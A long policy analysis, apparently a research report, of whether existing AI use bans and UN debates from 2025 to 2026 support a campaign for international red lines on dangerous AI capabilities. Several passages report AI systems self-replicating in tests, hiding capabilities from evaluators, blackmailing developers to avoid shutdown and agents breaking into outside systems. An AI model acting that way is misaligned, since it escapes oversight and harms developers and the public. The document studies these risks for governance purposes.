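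State practice on surveillance is the obvious test of this reply, and the limited evidence is discouraging. When UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Those countries still approved the sentence. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, called these technologies invasive but did not name any country that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Public criticism is one of the few ways to enforce soft law, and it has little effect unless someone names the countries breaking the norm.

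That evidence dates from the week of adoption, so it does not show whether any government later changed its practices, and the campaign does not name one that did. The campaign's own example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, suggests that the norm has had little influence in Washington. The United States was again a UNESCO member when the Pentagon objected to the company's restriction on mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon may not have planned such surveillance, but it was unwilling to let a supplier rule it out.

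Support for soft law can also disappear quickly. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but in December 2025 it was one of only six countries to vote against the next one. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the change of administration. The same change affects most of the texts that campaigners cite, because the Biden administration led resolution 78/265, signed the Council of Europe treaty and reached the understanding with Xi. A treaty in force would offer somewhat more protection because a new government would have to withdraw formally, though the Council of Europe treaty allows this with about three months' notice.

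Soft law therefore gives campaigners a plausible route to binding limits, but that route is much slower than the 15 months the Global Call gave governments to agree on red lines. The human rights covenants came 18 years after the Universal Declaration and took another 10 to enter into force. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and at the end of 2025 they still disagreed about whether new rules should be binding.

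## Does banning an AI use show that banning a dangerous AI capability is feasible?

Banning an AI use shows that governments can define an AI practice, forbid it and fine those who continue it. It is much weaker evidence that they could ban AI that can do something dangerous, because a capability ban would need a different kind of proof and would probably cost far more.

The organisers of the Global Call never set the precedent argument out step by step. To reach the conclusion they want, it would have to run roughly like this:

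1. Governments have banned some uses of AI.
2. Dangerous AI capabilities resemble those uses in the ways that made the bans possible.
3. Rival governments can agree on limits that some governments have adopted alone.
4. Therefore, governments can agree on an international ban on dangerous AI capabilities.

The EU has banned some uses of AI. It is less clear whether rival governments would agree to such bans, because none of the international texts the campaign cites contains a binding one. Even if China and the United States both adopted the EU's ban on social scoring, a sceptic could still doubt that they would ever agree to limit what their best models can do. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claimed resemblance between uses and capabilities.

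As an existence proof, governments' bans on some AI uses show only that AI bans are possible. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI is too vague or fast-moving for a legislature to ban any part of it. But a sceptic about capability bans can accept that a government is able to stop a housing office from scoring tenants and still doubt that it can stop a company from building a more powerful model.

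Bans on AI uses could provide a foundation or momentum for bans on AI capabilities even if the two kinds of ban have little in common. A legislature might reuse the inspectors it appointed to police social scoring, or might get used to banning things. But these are claims about what happens in practice, so campaigners need to point to a text that states could extend, or to a capability ban that an earlier use ban made easier.

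### Social scoring and self-replication compared

The table compares the EU's ban on social scoring with the ban on self-replicating AI that the campaign gives as an example. This example favors the view that the two kinds of ban are similar, because the campaign's backers consider self-replication one of the easier dangers to define.

| Question | Social scoring | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
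| Whom does the ban bind? | Any authority or company that supplies or uses a scoring system | Mainly the developers of advanced models |
| What does it forbid? | Rating people in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Building or deploying AI that can copy itself without human authorisation |
| Who could notice a breach? | The people scored, staff, auditors | The developer, and outside testers if it lets them in |
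| When does the harm happen? | As each person suffers bad treatment | After copies spread, perhaps irreversibly |
| What would prove compliance? | Records of how the organisation used its scores | Evidence that the system cannot copy itself, even if someone tries to make it |

A capability ban is in some ways more feasible than a use ban. Any town hall could score its residents, but few companies build frontier AI, so a regulator would have fewer organisations to watch. In a related proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that frontier AI laws cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Regulators can also test for a capability before a model's release, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

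Self-replication is hard to define. The IDAIS scientists would forbid any system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and they count building a new AI of similar ability as copying. The campaign's version requires authorisation but not assistance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more technically, as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its application code and the software environment it runs in.

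Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a chatbot running at busy times, and the agent starts three more copies of its own model on rented servers. This is ordinary engineering work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test built around a similar task. If nobody was supervising, the agent has replicated itself in the technical sense. Whether it has broken the campaign's rule depends on whether an instruction to keep the service running counts as explicit authorisation to make copies. It has probably broken the IDAIS rule, since no human helped.

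Lawyers routinely settle questions like this, and the social-scoring ban also has vague terms, such as "unjustified" treatment. Katalina Hernandez argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that vagueness matters more for catastrophic risks, because society can absorb an occasional wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not one about an AI system that threatens everyone.

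The two bans also differ in who would report a violation and whether the harm could be undone. A family that loses its place on a housing list can ask why, and an employee can leak the scoring rules. Self-replication may have no victim until the copies do something harmful, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a source or recover from them. A court can order a city to delete its scores and compensate its residents, but fining a developer would not recall copies already running in several countries.

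Hernandez considers the EU AI Act's list of banned practices a poor template for banning artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. She argues that companies may still develop the prohibited systems internally, that the penalties are mainly fines a rich company could treat as a business cost, and that enforcement comes only after deployment. The point about enforcement is somewhat overstated, because the Act also bans supplying most of these systems. But her point about development holds, and it matters more for self-replication than for social scoring because a self-replicating system, unlike a scoring system, could escape from the laboratory before it is deployed.

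She would rather copy the precise thresholds of nuclear arms control, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors use these figures as rough estimates of how much material a country would need for a bomb. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds companies and campaigners have proposed as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

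### What could a developer prove?

The campaign's backers acknowledge these difficulties. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, they suggest clarifying a vague red line by classing some behaviour as definitely acceptable and some as definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between. This would probably take a while, because their trial definition of power-seeking is broad. It covers any action that gives an AI system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which might include buying extra computing power because a user wanted a faster answer.

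The backers concede more about whether developers can show that their systems will stay within a red line. For many current language models, their answer is "probably they cannot". One reason is that nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output. Another is that a better analysis might well show that the model would cross the line. Language models learn largely by imitating what people write, and the backers think this can lead a model to copy itself out of an apparent urge for self-preservation.

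Ordinary testing wouldn't prove that a model can't breach a ban on a dangerous capability. If a developer tried three million randomly chosen prompts and saw no breach, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one such prompt in a million causes one. But attackers search for the rare wording that gets past a model's safeguards, so they could have a reliable way to make the model misbehave even if its average failure rate is very low.

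RepliBench, a set of tests built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), breaks self-replication into component tasks and simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, so failure is useful evidence of safety, but success on every task doesn't show that a model could carry out the whole process. As models improve, regulators will therefore get less evidence of safety from the tests, but still no proof that anyone has broken a ban. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do.

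Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, and none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in the real world. They found only two studies of autonomous replication, and the results conflicted. They think it may be impossible to gather better evidence on the most dangerous properties responsibly, presumably because the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet is to let it try. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that newer models have replicated themselves in controlled tests, so a strict capability ban might already apply to existing systems.

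The campaign's backers reply that the burden of proof belongs with developers. They compare AI to nuclear power, where an operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a plant. The regulator bases that requirement on how much safety the public needs, even if the operator doesn't yet know how to meet it. The backers argue that a developer that cannot show that its system is safe enough should design a different kind of system, and that humanity should not have to run a substantial risk of extinction because developers don't understand what they are building.

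Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe is a good answer to the charge that a red line is pointless if nobody can prove compliance, because a regulator could refuse permission when proof is missing. But it makes the ban much harder to achieve politically. Developers probably cannot prove safety for many current models, so the rule would keep those models off the market until someone invents a better method. Nuclear engineers can at least estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable method. The social-scoring ban is no precedent for this requirement, since a company doesn't need to prove anything before it sells ordinary scoring software. The safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft are closer precedents.

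How much a ban would cost businesses may matter more than any of this. Europe's ban on social scoring left ordinary credit scoring legal, and no large industry depended on the practices it banned. But a model needs skills such as writing code, renting servers and making payments to copy itself, and customers will pay for those skills. A company could train a model not to copy itself and lose little, but removing the ability altogether might make the model much less useful. Nobody defends scoring library users on national security grounds, but experts at a workshop run by one of the campaign's organisers expected governments and companies to cite national security, particularly the race with China, to escape limits on advanced AI.

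### Could negotiators extend the bans that exist?

Schwab and colleagues carried out the best test of the foundation claim. They searched the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that do not build frontier models, including the EU, Brazil, India and Japan, and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. They asked whether these prohibitions could provide material for an international agreement on red lines and concluded that they largely could not. One of them works at The Future Society, which helped organise the Global Call, so they had no obvious motive to reach that conclusion.

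Those figures make capability bans look more established than they are, because they include voluntary guidance and bills that no parliament has passed. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (roughly five). Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. The whole sample contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

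Existing provisions on loss of control have little wording in common. Ethics guidelines in the Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. Indian guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in some circumstances. The Australian state of New South Wales comes closest to the campaign's example. Its assessment framework for its own government agencies covers limits on self-replication and the ability to shut a system down in real time. A diplomat could borrow from that framework, but it governs only what one state's agencies use, and most developers of frontier AI are elsewhere.

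The study leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, and all military and national security rules. Relevant prohibitions might exist among the rules it omits, but the campaign's own list doesn't contain any.

Its findings also cast some doubt on the momentum claim. Prohibitions are most common where countries already had a suitable law, such as a criminal code or an online safety act. A parliament that has long outlawed images of child abuse can add AI-made images with a short amendment, because the law already specifies what is forbidden, who must obey and who enforces it. No such law exists for self-replicating software. This suggests that AI bans tend to extend older bans on the same conduct, and that a ban on social scoring would do little to bring about a ban on self-replication.

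Enforcement is another problem with copying existing bans. Red lines are supposed to be absolute, but 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the sample include no way to detect a breach. Conditional bans more often do, because they are usually part of a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

Schwab and colleagues see more promise in the bodies that test AI. Eleven of the jurisdictions have one, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Other governments could give their testers similar powers without first agreeing on which capabilities to prohibit. This would provide some foundation for red lines, though not one that comes from the ban on social scoring.

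Like the campaigns against superintelligence, researchers who write about limits on capabilities generally look outside AI for precedents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces red lines to humanitarian law and arms control. It describes the rules on "dual-use research of concern", which cover biological research that someone could misuse to cause mass harm, as the most technically mature attempt to govern such capabilities by thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the nuclear analogy is limited because the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an existing threat, while the draft would prevent a new one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts more weight on political will. It is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but notes that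 governments have often made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted something badly enough. If that is right, a frightening AI incident might do more to bring about a capability ban than use bans would.

### The Athens Roundtable session

The campaign's supporters had doubts about a treaty within three months of the launch. On 4 December 2025, The Future Society held a closed-door session in London on red lines, as part of its annual Athens Roundtable. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries attended, including people from governments, frontier AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion without attributing views to individuals.

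Participants broadly agreed that the most practical route was for countries to gradually align their existing rules rather than wait for an ambitious treaty. Governments could write red lines into public procurement contracts, financing arrangements and sector-specific rules. They could also adapt a shared model law, or coordinate enforcement of data protection, consumer protection and competition law. Participants expected governments to avoid binding international limits for now because of geopolitical rivalry and worries about competitiveness.

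This is a version of the foundation claim, but it relies more on ordinary regulation than on AI bans. If a government buys only AI that has undergone a certain safety test, every supplier has a reason to run the test, and the government needs no other country's consent. This purchasing rule would work less well against a developer that doesn't need government customers, or one that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use.

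On weapons, several participants wanted to rely on the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties because they feared a new treaty might be weaker. They hoped court rulings could establish that the old prohibitions cover AI. The biological weapons treaty already requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing such weapons, and a lawyer could argue that this includes stopping the release of a model that would help someone develop them. But the treaty has no court, so it isn't clear who would issue the ruling.

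In the discussion of loss of control, some participants proposed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services. This might narrow the gap between uses and capabilities, because the rule would govern what a company lets its model do, and an inspector could check the model's permissions without having to prove what it is capable of. But participants recognized that a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade a person to get the access for it. They also thought any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, because companies already use AI to help build better AI.

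The session is modest evidence, because a campaign organiser ran it and wrote it up, and not everyone supported the specific proposals. The reported caution about treaties is more persuasive, because the organiser had a strong incentive to report enthusiasm for a treaty.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines says the same six areas of risk came up in each of six workshops, and this session was also one of them. Those areas do not include social scoring or mass surveillance, which are the uses with the clearest existing bans and the ones the campaign cites from UNESCO. The London participants did discuss surveillance. The Future Society lists human rights and justice as a separate area of concern, with a proposed ban on using AI to monitor people for their political beliefs, but this area is not one of the six.

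Schwab and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out mass surveillance. The six areas cover 43% of the prohibitions they found, compared with 54% for the areas discussed in London. Eight of the EU's prohibitions, including those on scraping faces and on real-time biometric identification, fit none of the six. The campaign still lists mass surveillance among its examples of possible red lines. Binding EU bans also cover two of the six areas, manipulation and children's safety. Negotiators would find very little in existing AI bans to build on for loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking.

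## Have governments and UN bodies that favour limits used the precedent argument?

Governments and UN officials have asked for many limits on AI since the Global Call began, but there is little sign that existing AI bans persuaded them. More than 70 governments spoke at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, and none cited an existing AI ban as a reason for a new one. Those that cited a precedent mostly cited arms control. A few praised the EU AI Act or the Council of Europe treaty, but as examples of good regulation rather than as prohibitions.

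The debate is a useful test because it began two days after the campaign's launch, while ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio also told them about the campaign when he briefed the Council at the start, saying that some 200 experts, former heads of state and Nobel laureates had come together to support international red lines. The UN's automatic transcripts of the three sittings garble some names but cover every national speech.

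Ministers were discussing international peace and security, however, so other precedents were more relevant. Most of those who wanted a ban wanted to ban autonomous weapons. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty both exclude defence, so neither would have helped them much. A minister with a few minutes to speak may also leave out an argument he or she accepts. One speaker's silence therefore means very little, and even the silence of all of them doesn't show that the precedent argument has failed in private meetings.

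The table covers the speeches that came closest to the campaign's position, along with China's and two later statements.

| Statement | Limits it asked for | Used the term "red lines"? | Cited an existing AI ban as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, September 2025 | A treaty banning autonomous weapons; human decisions on nuclear use | No | No; cited arms control and aviation safety |
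| China, September 2025 | Human control of AI; no lethal autonomous weapons | No | No; cited its own initiatives |
| France, September 2025 | No life-or-death decisions by autonomous weapons | No | No; mentioned EU rules on high-risk uses |
| President of the European Council, September 2025 | Global standards and accountability | No | No; cited the AI Act as a framework |
| Nordic countries, September 2025 | Regulation based on international law | No | No; mentioned the UNESCO Recommendation |
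| Switzerland, September 2025 | Stronger governance | No | No; cited the Council of Europe treaty |
| Sierra Leone, September 2025 | No use of generative AI tools against civilians | No | No; cited a General Assembly resolution |
| Guatemala, September 2025 | No self-improvement, self-replication or help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No; cited humanitarian law |
| Volker Türk, September 2026 | Agreed limits on what AI may ever do | Yes | Unclear |
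| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, but no shared risk limits | Not in its preamble | Not in its preamble |

### Guatemala's red lines

Guatemala was the only government in the 2025 debate to propose red lines by name. At the second sitting, its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Security Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens international peace. His examples were recursive self-improvement, autonomous replication, and help with creating weapons of mass destruction. The campaign or the IDAIS scientists had already proposed limits on each of these, so their ideas may have reached his ministry.

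In his wider case for limits, Martínez relied on humanitarian law, which prohibits certain weapons and restricts the use of all others. He also backed an appeal by Guterres and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He cited no AI ban, and none would have fitted his examples very well.

He also chose a different forum from the campaign. Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could impose a red line without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, and the United States had told the Council a day earlier that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Guatemala had no seat on the Council and has no frontier AI company, so it risked little by making the proposal.

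The Council analysis that CeSIA's research agenda cites groups supporters of regulation with supporters of red lines. Campaigners should count the two separately, because most speakers in the 2025 debate wanted rules of some kind, but the only government that asked for red lines was not a Council member.

Others proposed prohibitions without using the term "red line". At least eight delegations, including Portugal, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See, wanted a ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles the Holy See's foreign relations, came close to the idea of a red line when he said that replacing human judgment with technology in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries". Like Guatemala, these delegations argued from humanitarian law, human dignity or the danger of escalation.

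### The precedents that ministers chose

Guterres made the most explicit argument from precedent. According to the UN's transcript, he told the Council that "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", countries had responded to destabilising technologies by agreeing rules and building institutions. The campaign already cites arms control as a precedent, but aviation regulation works differently. Regulators let an airline fly if its aircraft and crews meet safety standards, and they ban very little outright, so aviation is a better precedent for testing and licensing AI than for red lines.

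The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, likewise recalled that earlier generations had built institutions to govern nuclear energy and weapons. He did not mention the EU's AI bans, which had by then applied in Greece for more than seven months.

Morocco's representative suggested a more specific precedent, Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted it in 2004 without a new treaty, and an AI version could require every government to stop such groups from acquiring dangerous systems. This would address misuse by those groups but leave governments free to build the same systems.

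Costa Rica wanted members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss the risks of AI at their next review conference. Like the chemical weapons inspectorate's work on AI, the proposal would apply an existing treaty to a new tool.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was more doubtful about the comparison with weapons. He acknowledged that treaties had helped counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but said that those weapons are hard to acquire and transfer, while AI has no physical borders. He still favoured international rules, and quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky's view that rules for AI in weapons are as urgent as preventing nuclear proliferation. His objection is awkward for the campaign because his government wants at least part of what the campaign wants.

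No government, including China and the United States, mentioned the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres and Guatemala called for human control over nuclear weapons, and several other speakers raised the danger of putting AI in nuclear command systems. The understanding was the obvious precedent to cite, since the two leading AI powers had reached it less than a year earlier. The Trump administration may not have wanted to advertise an achievement of its predecessor, but that doesn't explain why everyone else left it out.

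### Surveillance and the UNESCO Recommendation

Several governments complained about surveillance in the debate. Their complaints are the debate's one fairer test of the precedent argument, because UNESCO's members had already agreed in a 2021 text on AI that the technology should not be used for mass surveillance.

At the second sitting, Kenya's minister warned that mass surveillance threatens privacy and human rights. Burundi's foreign minister listed it among several practices that urgently needed international standards to regulate them. The Maldives expressed concern about governments using algorithms to watch and silence people. At the third sitting, Malaysia condemned Israel's use of facial recognition and biometric surveillance in Gaza, and Canada criticised authoritarian states that use AI to monitor activists and minorities.

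None of the five cited the UNESCO sentence. Burundi's omission is the most striking, because its minister asked for international standards on a practice for which UNESCO already had one. He relied instead on the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. He may have thought the UNESCO Recommendation too weak to count, or never have heard of the sentence. Either explanation weakens the argument of a campaign that lists the sentence as something to build on.

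UNESCO's practical help was better known. The Democratic Republic of the Congo said it had used UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, and had approved its first national AI report in June 2025 as a result. Cambodia had completed a similar assessment. UNESCO's work on AI therefore does influence governments, though in these speeches it did so through advice on developing AI policy.

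The five Nordic countries were the only ones to name the Recommendation itself. Iceland's foreign minister, speaking for all five, said it was important to consider work by other UN bodies, such as the Recommendation. She wanted the Council to support regulation that protects dignity and privacy, but she didn't mention social scoring or mass surveillance.

### European governments on European law

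António Costa, the president of the European Council, came closest to the precedent argument, using an existing AI law as a reason for international action. He described the AI Act as the world's first comprehensive regulatory framework for reliable AI, then called for "the same ambition at international level".

Costa's remarks still fall short of using the precedent argument, because he cited the Act as a framework and did not mention its bans. "Ambition" could refer to testing, transparency or anything else in the law. The most dangerous development he named was lethal autonomous weapons, which the Act does not cover. For these, he cited a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which all EU members had signed.

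France's representative said at the first sitting that his country was implementing the European rules "governing high risk uses". He was referring to the law's requirements for permitted systems and did not mention the systems it prohibits. He strongly supported a ban on life-or-death decisions by autonomous weapons, but he based this on humanitarian law.

Montenegro promised to align its first national AI strategy with the Act's highest standards. This is evidence that the EU's rules can spread, but Montenegro probably made the promise because it hopes to join the EU, which requires new members to adopt EU law, and not because it was persuaded of the rules' merits. Countries that can't expect to join, such as Brazil and Kenya, don't have this reason to copy the bans.

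European politicians may have had good reasons not to mention Article 5. The US government was hostile to international regulation, and a speech urging the world to adopt Europe's list of banned practices might have confirmed its suspicions. The listed practices also had little to do with war. But Costa did want other countries to follow Europe's example, and he could have briefly mentioned the bans if he had thought they were the most persuasive part of it.

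Four governments mentioned the Council of Europe treaty approvingly. Lithuania, where it opened for signature, called itself the treaty's champion, and Georgia and Canada said they were pleased to have signed it. Switzerland, which helped broker the text, called it a good example of binding standards on transparency and non-discrimination. None of them claimed that it bans anything, so they were more careful than the campaign's companion article, which describes the treaty as including a moratorium.

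Brando Benifei, who worked on the AI Act before signing the Global Call, is well placed to argue that one AI ban can lead to another. His support for the Call suggests that he doesn't think the Act is enough. But his signature alone doesn't show that he has used the precedent argument, since he may have signed only because he fears the most advanced systems.

### Building on texts that contain no ban

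Several governments described texts that prohibit little or nothing as a foundation to build on. Uzbekistan's representative said that four General Assembly resolutions on AI together formed "a solid normative foundation" and asked the Security Council to complement them with work on peace and security.

Japan described how one voluntary text had led to another. In 2023 it led the launch of the Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop AI. A reporting framework followed in February 2025 so that others could check how companies were applying the code, but it did not turn the code into law.

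Sierra Leone came closest to deriving a new prohibition from an existing text. Its foreign minister praised the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which he said emphasises that AI should not be used to undermine peace or repress human rights. Later in the speech, he called for global norms that include an "outright prohibition" on using tools with generative AI against civilians and civilian infrastructure. He did not say that the resolution justified the prohibition or made it easier to achieve. The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, so he was mostly asking states to confirm that this rule also covers attacks that use AI.

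These speeches suggest that diplomats like to present new work as a continuation of earlier agreements, which is encouraging for the campaign's strategy of citing existing texts. But the diplomats mostly cited broad resolutions that nearly every government could accept, and those texts prohibit the least.

### China and Russia

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". Campaigners have quoted this speech as support. The limit it favours is fairly narrow, because a weapon that chooses its own targets after a person switches it on might not count as operating without human intervention.

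Ma cited several Chinese initiatives to support his position, including a 2021 position paper on military AI, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a proposed world organisation for AI cooperation. He did not mention China's binding rules on generative AI, which the campaign's allies count among existing prohibitions, or the UNESCO Recommendation, which China had approved. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), likewise stressed the urgent need for a global consensus and presented Xi's initiative as the way to reach one.

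Much of the speech was about access to technology. Ma opposed the cutting of supply chains, "artificially imposed technological barriers" and an overly broad idea of national security, all of which are Chinese complaints about American export controls. The next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, he argued that all countries have a right to develop AI and should take part equally in decisions about it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). He also opposed using AI to maintain hegemony.

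A capability ban would have to meet those conditions. China might accept a ban that restricted American companies as much as Chinese ones, but would probably reject one it thought preserved an American lead.

Russia objected to some of the texts that campaigners want to build on. Its representative complained that the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had excluded most developing countries, and said that the documents they produced "cannot serve as a foundation for future work". He came close to directly rejecting the campaigners' claim that these texts are a foundation, at least for the Seoul commitments. His complaint about exclusion would not apply to the UNESCO Recommendation, which Russia helped to negotiate. He also criticised rules that divide AI applications into good and bad, and asked who would decide.

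### The Security Council returns to AI in 2026

By September 2026 governments had more reason to worry about AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that year's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

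France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to cause harm. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article. He urged states to write common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that countries would gain AI's full benefits only with regulation.

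China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's representative supported human control of AI but wanted each state to decide what form it should take, so this support would be of limited use to the campaign for international red lines. Press accounts of the meeting mention no appeal to an existing AI ban, but they are brief and could easily have left one out.

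The most specific prohibition reported from the meeting came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A ban on this use of AI would be much easier to agree on than a ban on an AI capability, because states have already outlawed biological weapons.

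OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. If governments enforced that principle, developers would bear the burden of proof, as the campaign's backers want. Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A regulator could refuse a licence to a system that crosses a red line, but licensing also works without an agreed list of prohibitions. Bengio's demand has many precedents outside AI, since governments already license nuclear plants and medicines.

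### Volker Türk's threshold

Two weeks before that meeting, Volker Türk made the strongest call for red lines by a senior UN official. Stanciuc reported that he asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what the technology should never be allowed to do. This group is much smaller than the UN's membership. It would include countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and those countries could enforce a red line by refusing to sell to a developer that crossed it.

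Türk also suggested a possible red line. In his view, an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He was treating bad behaviour as evidence of a dangerous capability, which combines bans on behaviour with bans on capability, two kinds that the campaign tends not to distinguish. Under such a rule, a developer might have to withdraw a model after one escape, even if it could show that it had fixed the fault.

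Both of his examples had already happened in some form. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, after which 15 American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. Several companies had reported blackmail in published evaluations of their models. Incidents like these give officials a reason for new limits that does not depend on earlier bans. They also answer one reader's objection to the Global Call, that governments banned weapons only after seeing what those weapons do.

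It is unclear whether Türk cited an existing AI ban elsewhere in his speech. He could have cited Michelle Bachelet's earlier appeal for a ban. But no existing ban covers an AI system that escapes or resists shutdown, so for this threshold he would have needed a precedent from outside AI.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States sent its Treasury secretary to the discussions but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

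Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French presidency, lists the earlier efforts its signatories were building on: the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the Security Council's September meeting and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last is a Finnish–Norwegian initiative, apparently the declaration by heads of state and government that CeSIA and its allies had welcomed that month.

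This list is good evidence of which precedents governments find useful. The signatories built on voluntary promises and meetings, two of which, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, also appear on the Global Call's website. They left out the EU AI Act, even though three of the six countries are EU members and have to enforce it. This may be because the Act does not bind Canada or Bahrain, or because American companies were signing too.

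They also used those precedents for a different purpose. Their first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", with shared technical standards and tools. The Paris Call therefore supports the view that AI agreements can grow out of earlier ones, although here the earlier agreements were the basis for a commitment to testing.

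The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, which relates to one of the Global Call's examples, the ban on systems that people cannot switch off after losing control of them. This promise is weaker than a ban on systems without such a mechanism, and it applies only to companies that chose to sign. CeSIA, one of the campaign's organisers, complained that the agreement lacks teeth. It contains no shared limits on risk, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous and still release it without crossing any limit the signatories had agreed.

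### The end-of-2026 goal

Governments do not appear to have met the Global Call's deadline. The call asked for an international agreement on red lines with working enforcement, and there was no sign of one by early December 2026. The Paris Call, the most recent large agreement on frontier AI, came less than two months before the deadline. It set no shared limits, and neither the United States nor China joined it.

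The campaign's more modest goal was for negotiations to begin by then. A General Assembly resolution passed in the last weeks of December and inviting negotiations would technically be in time. But in October the Center on International Cooperation described scattered efforts, including coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes that were still young. It thought these efforts "might eventually meet" at the UN, which does not suggest that treaty talks were about to open.

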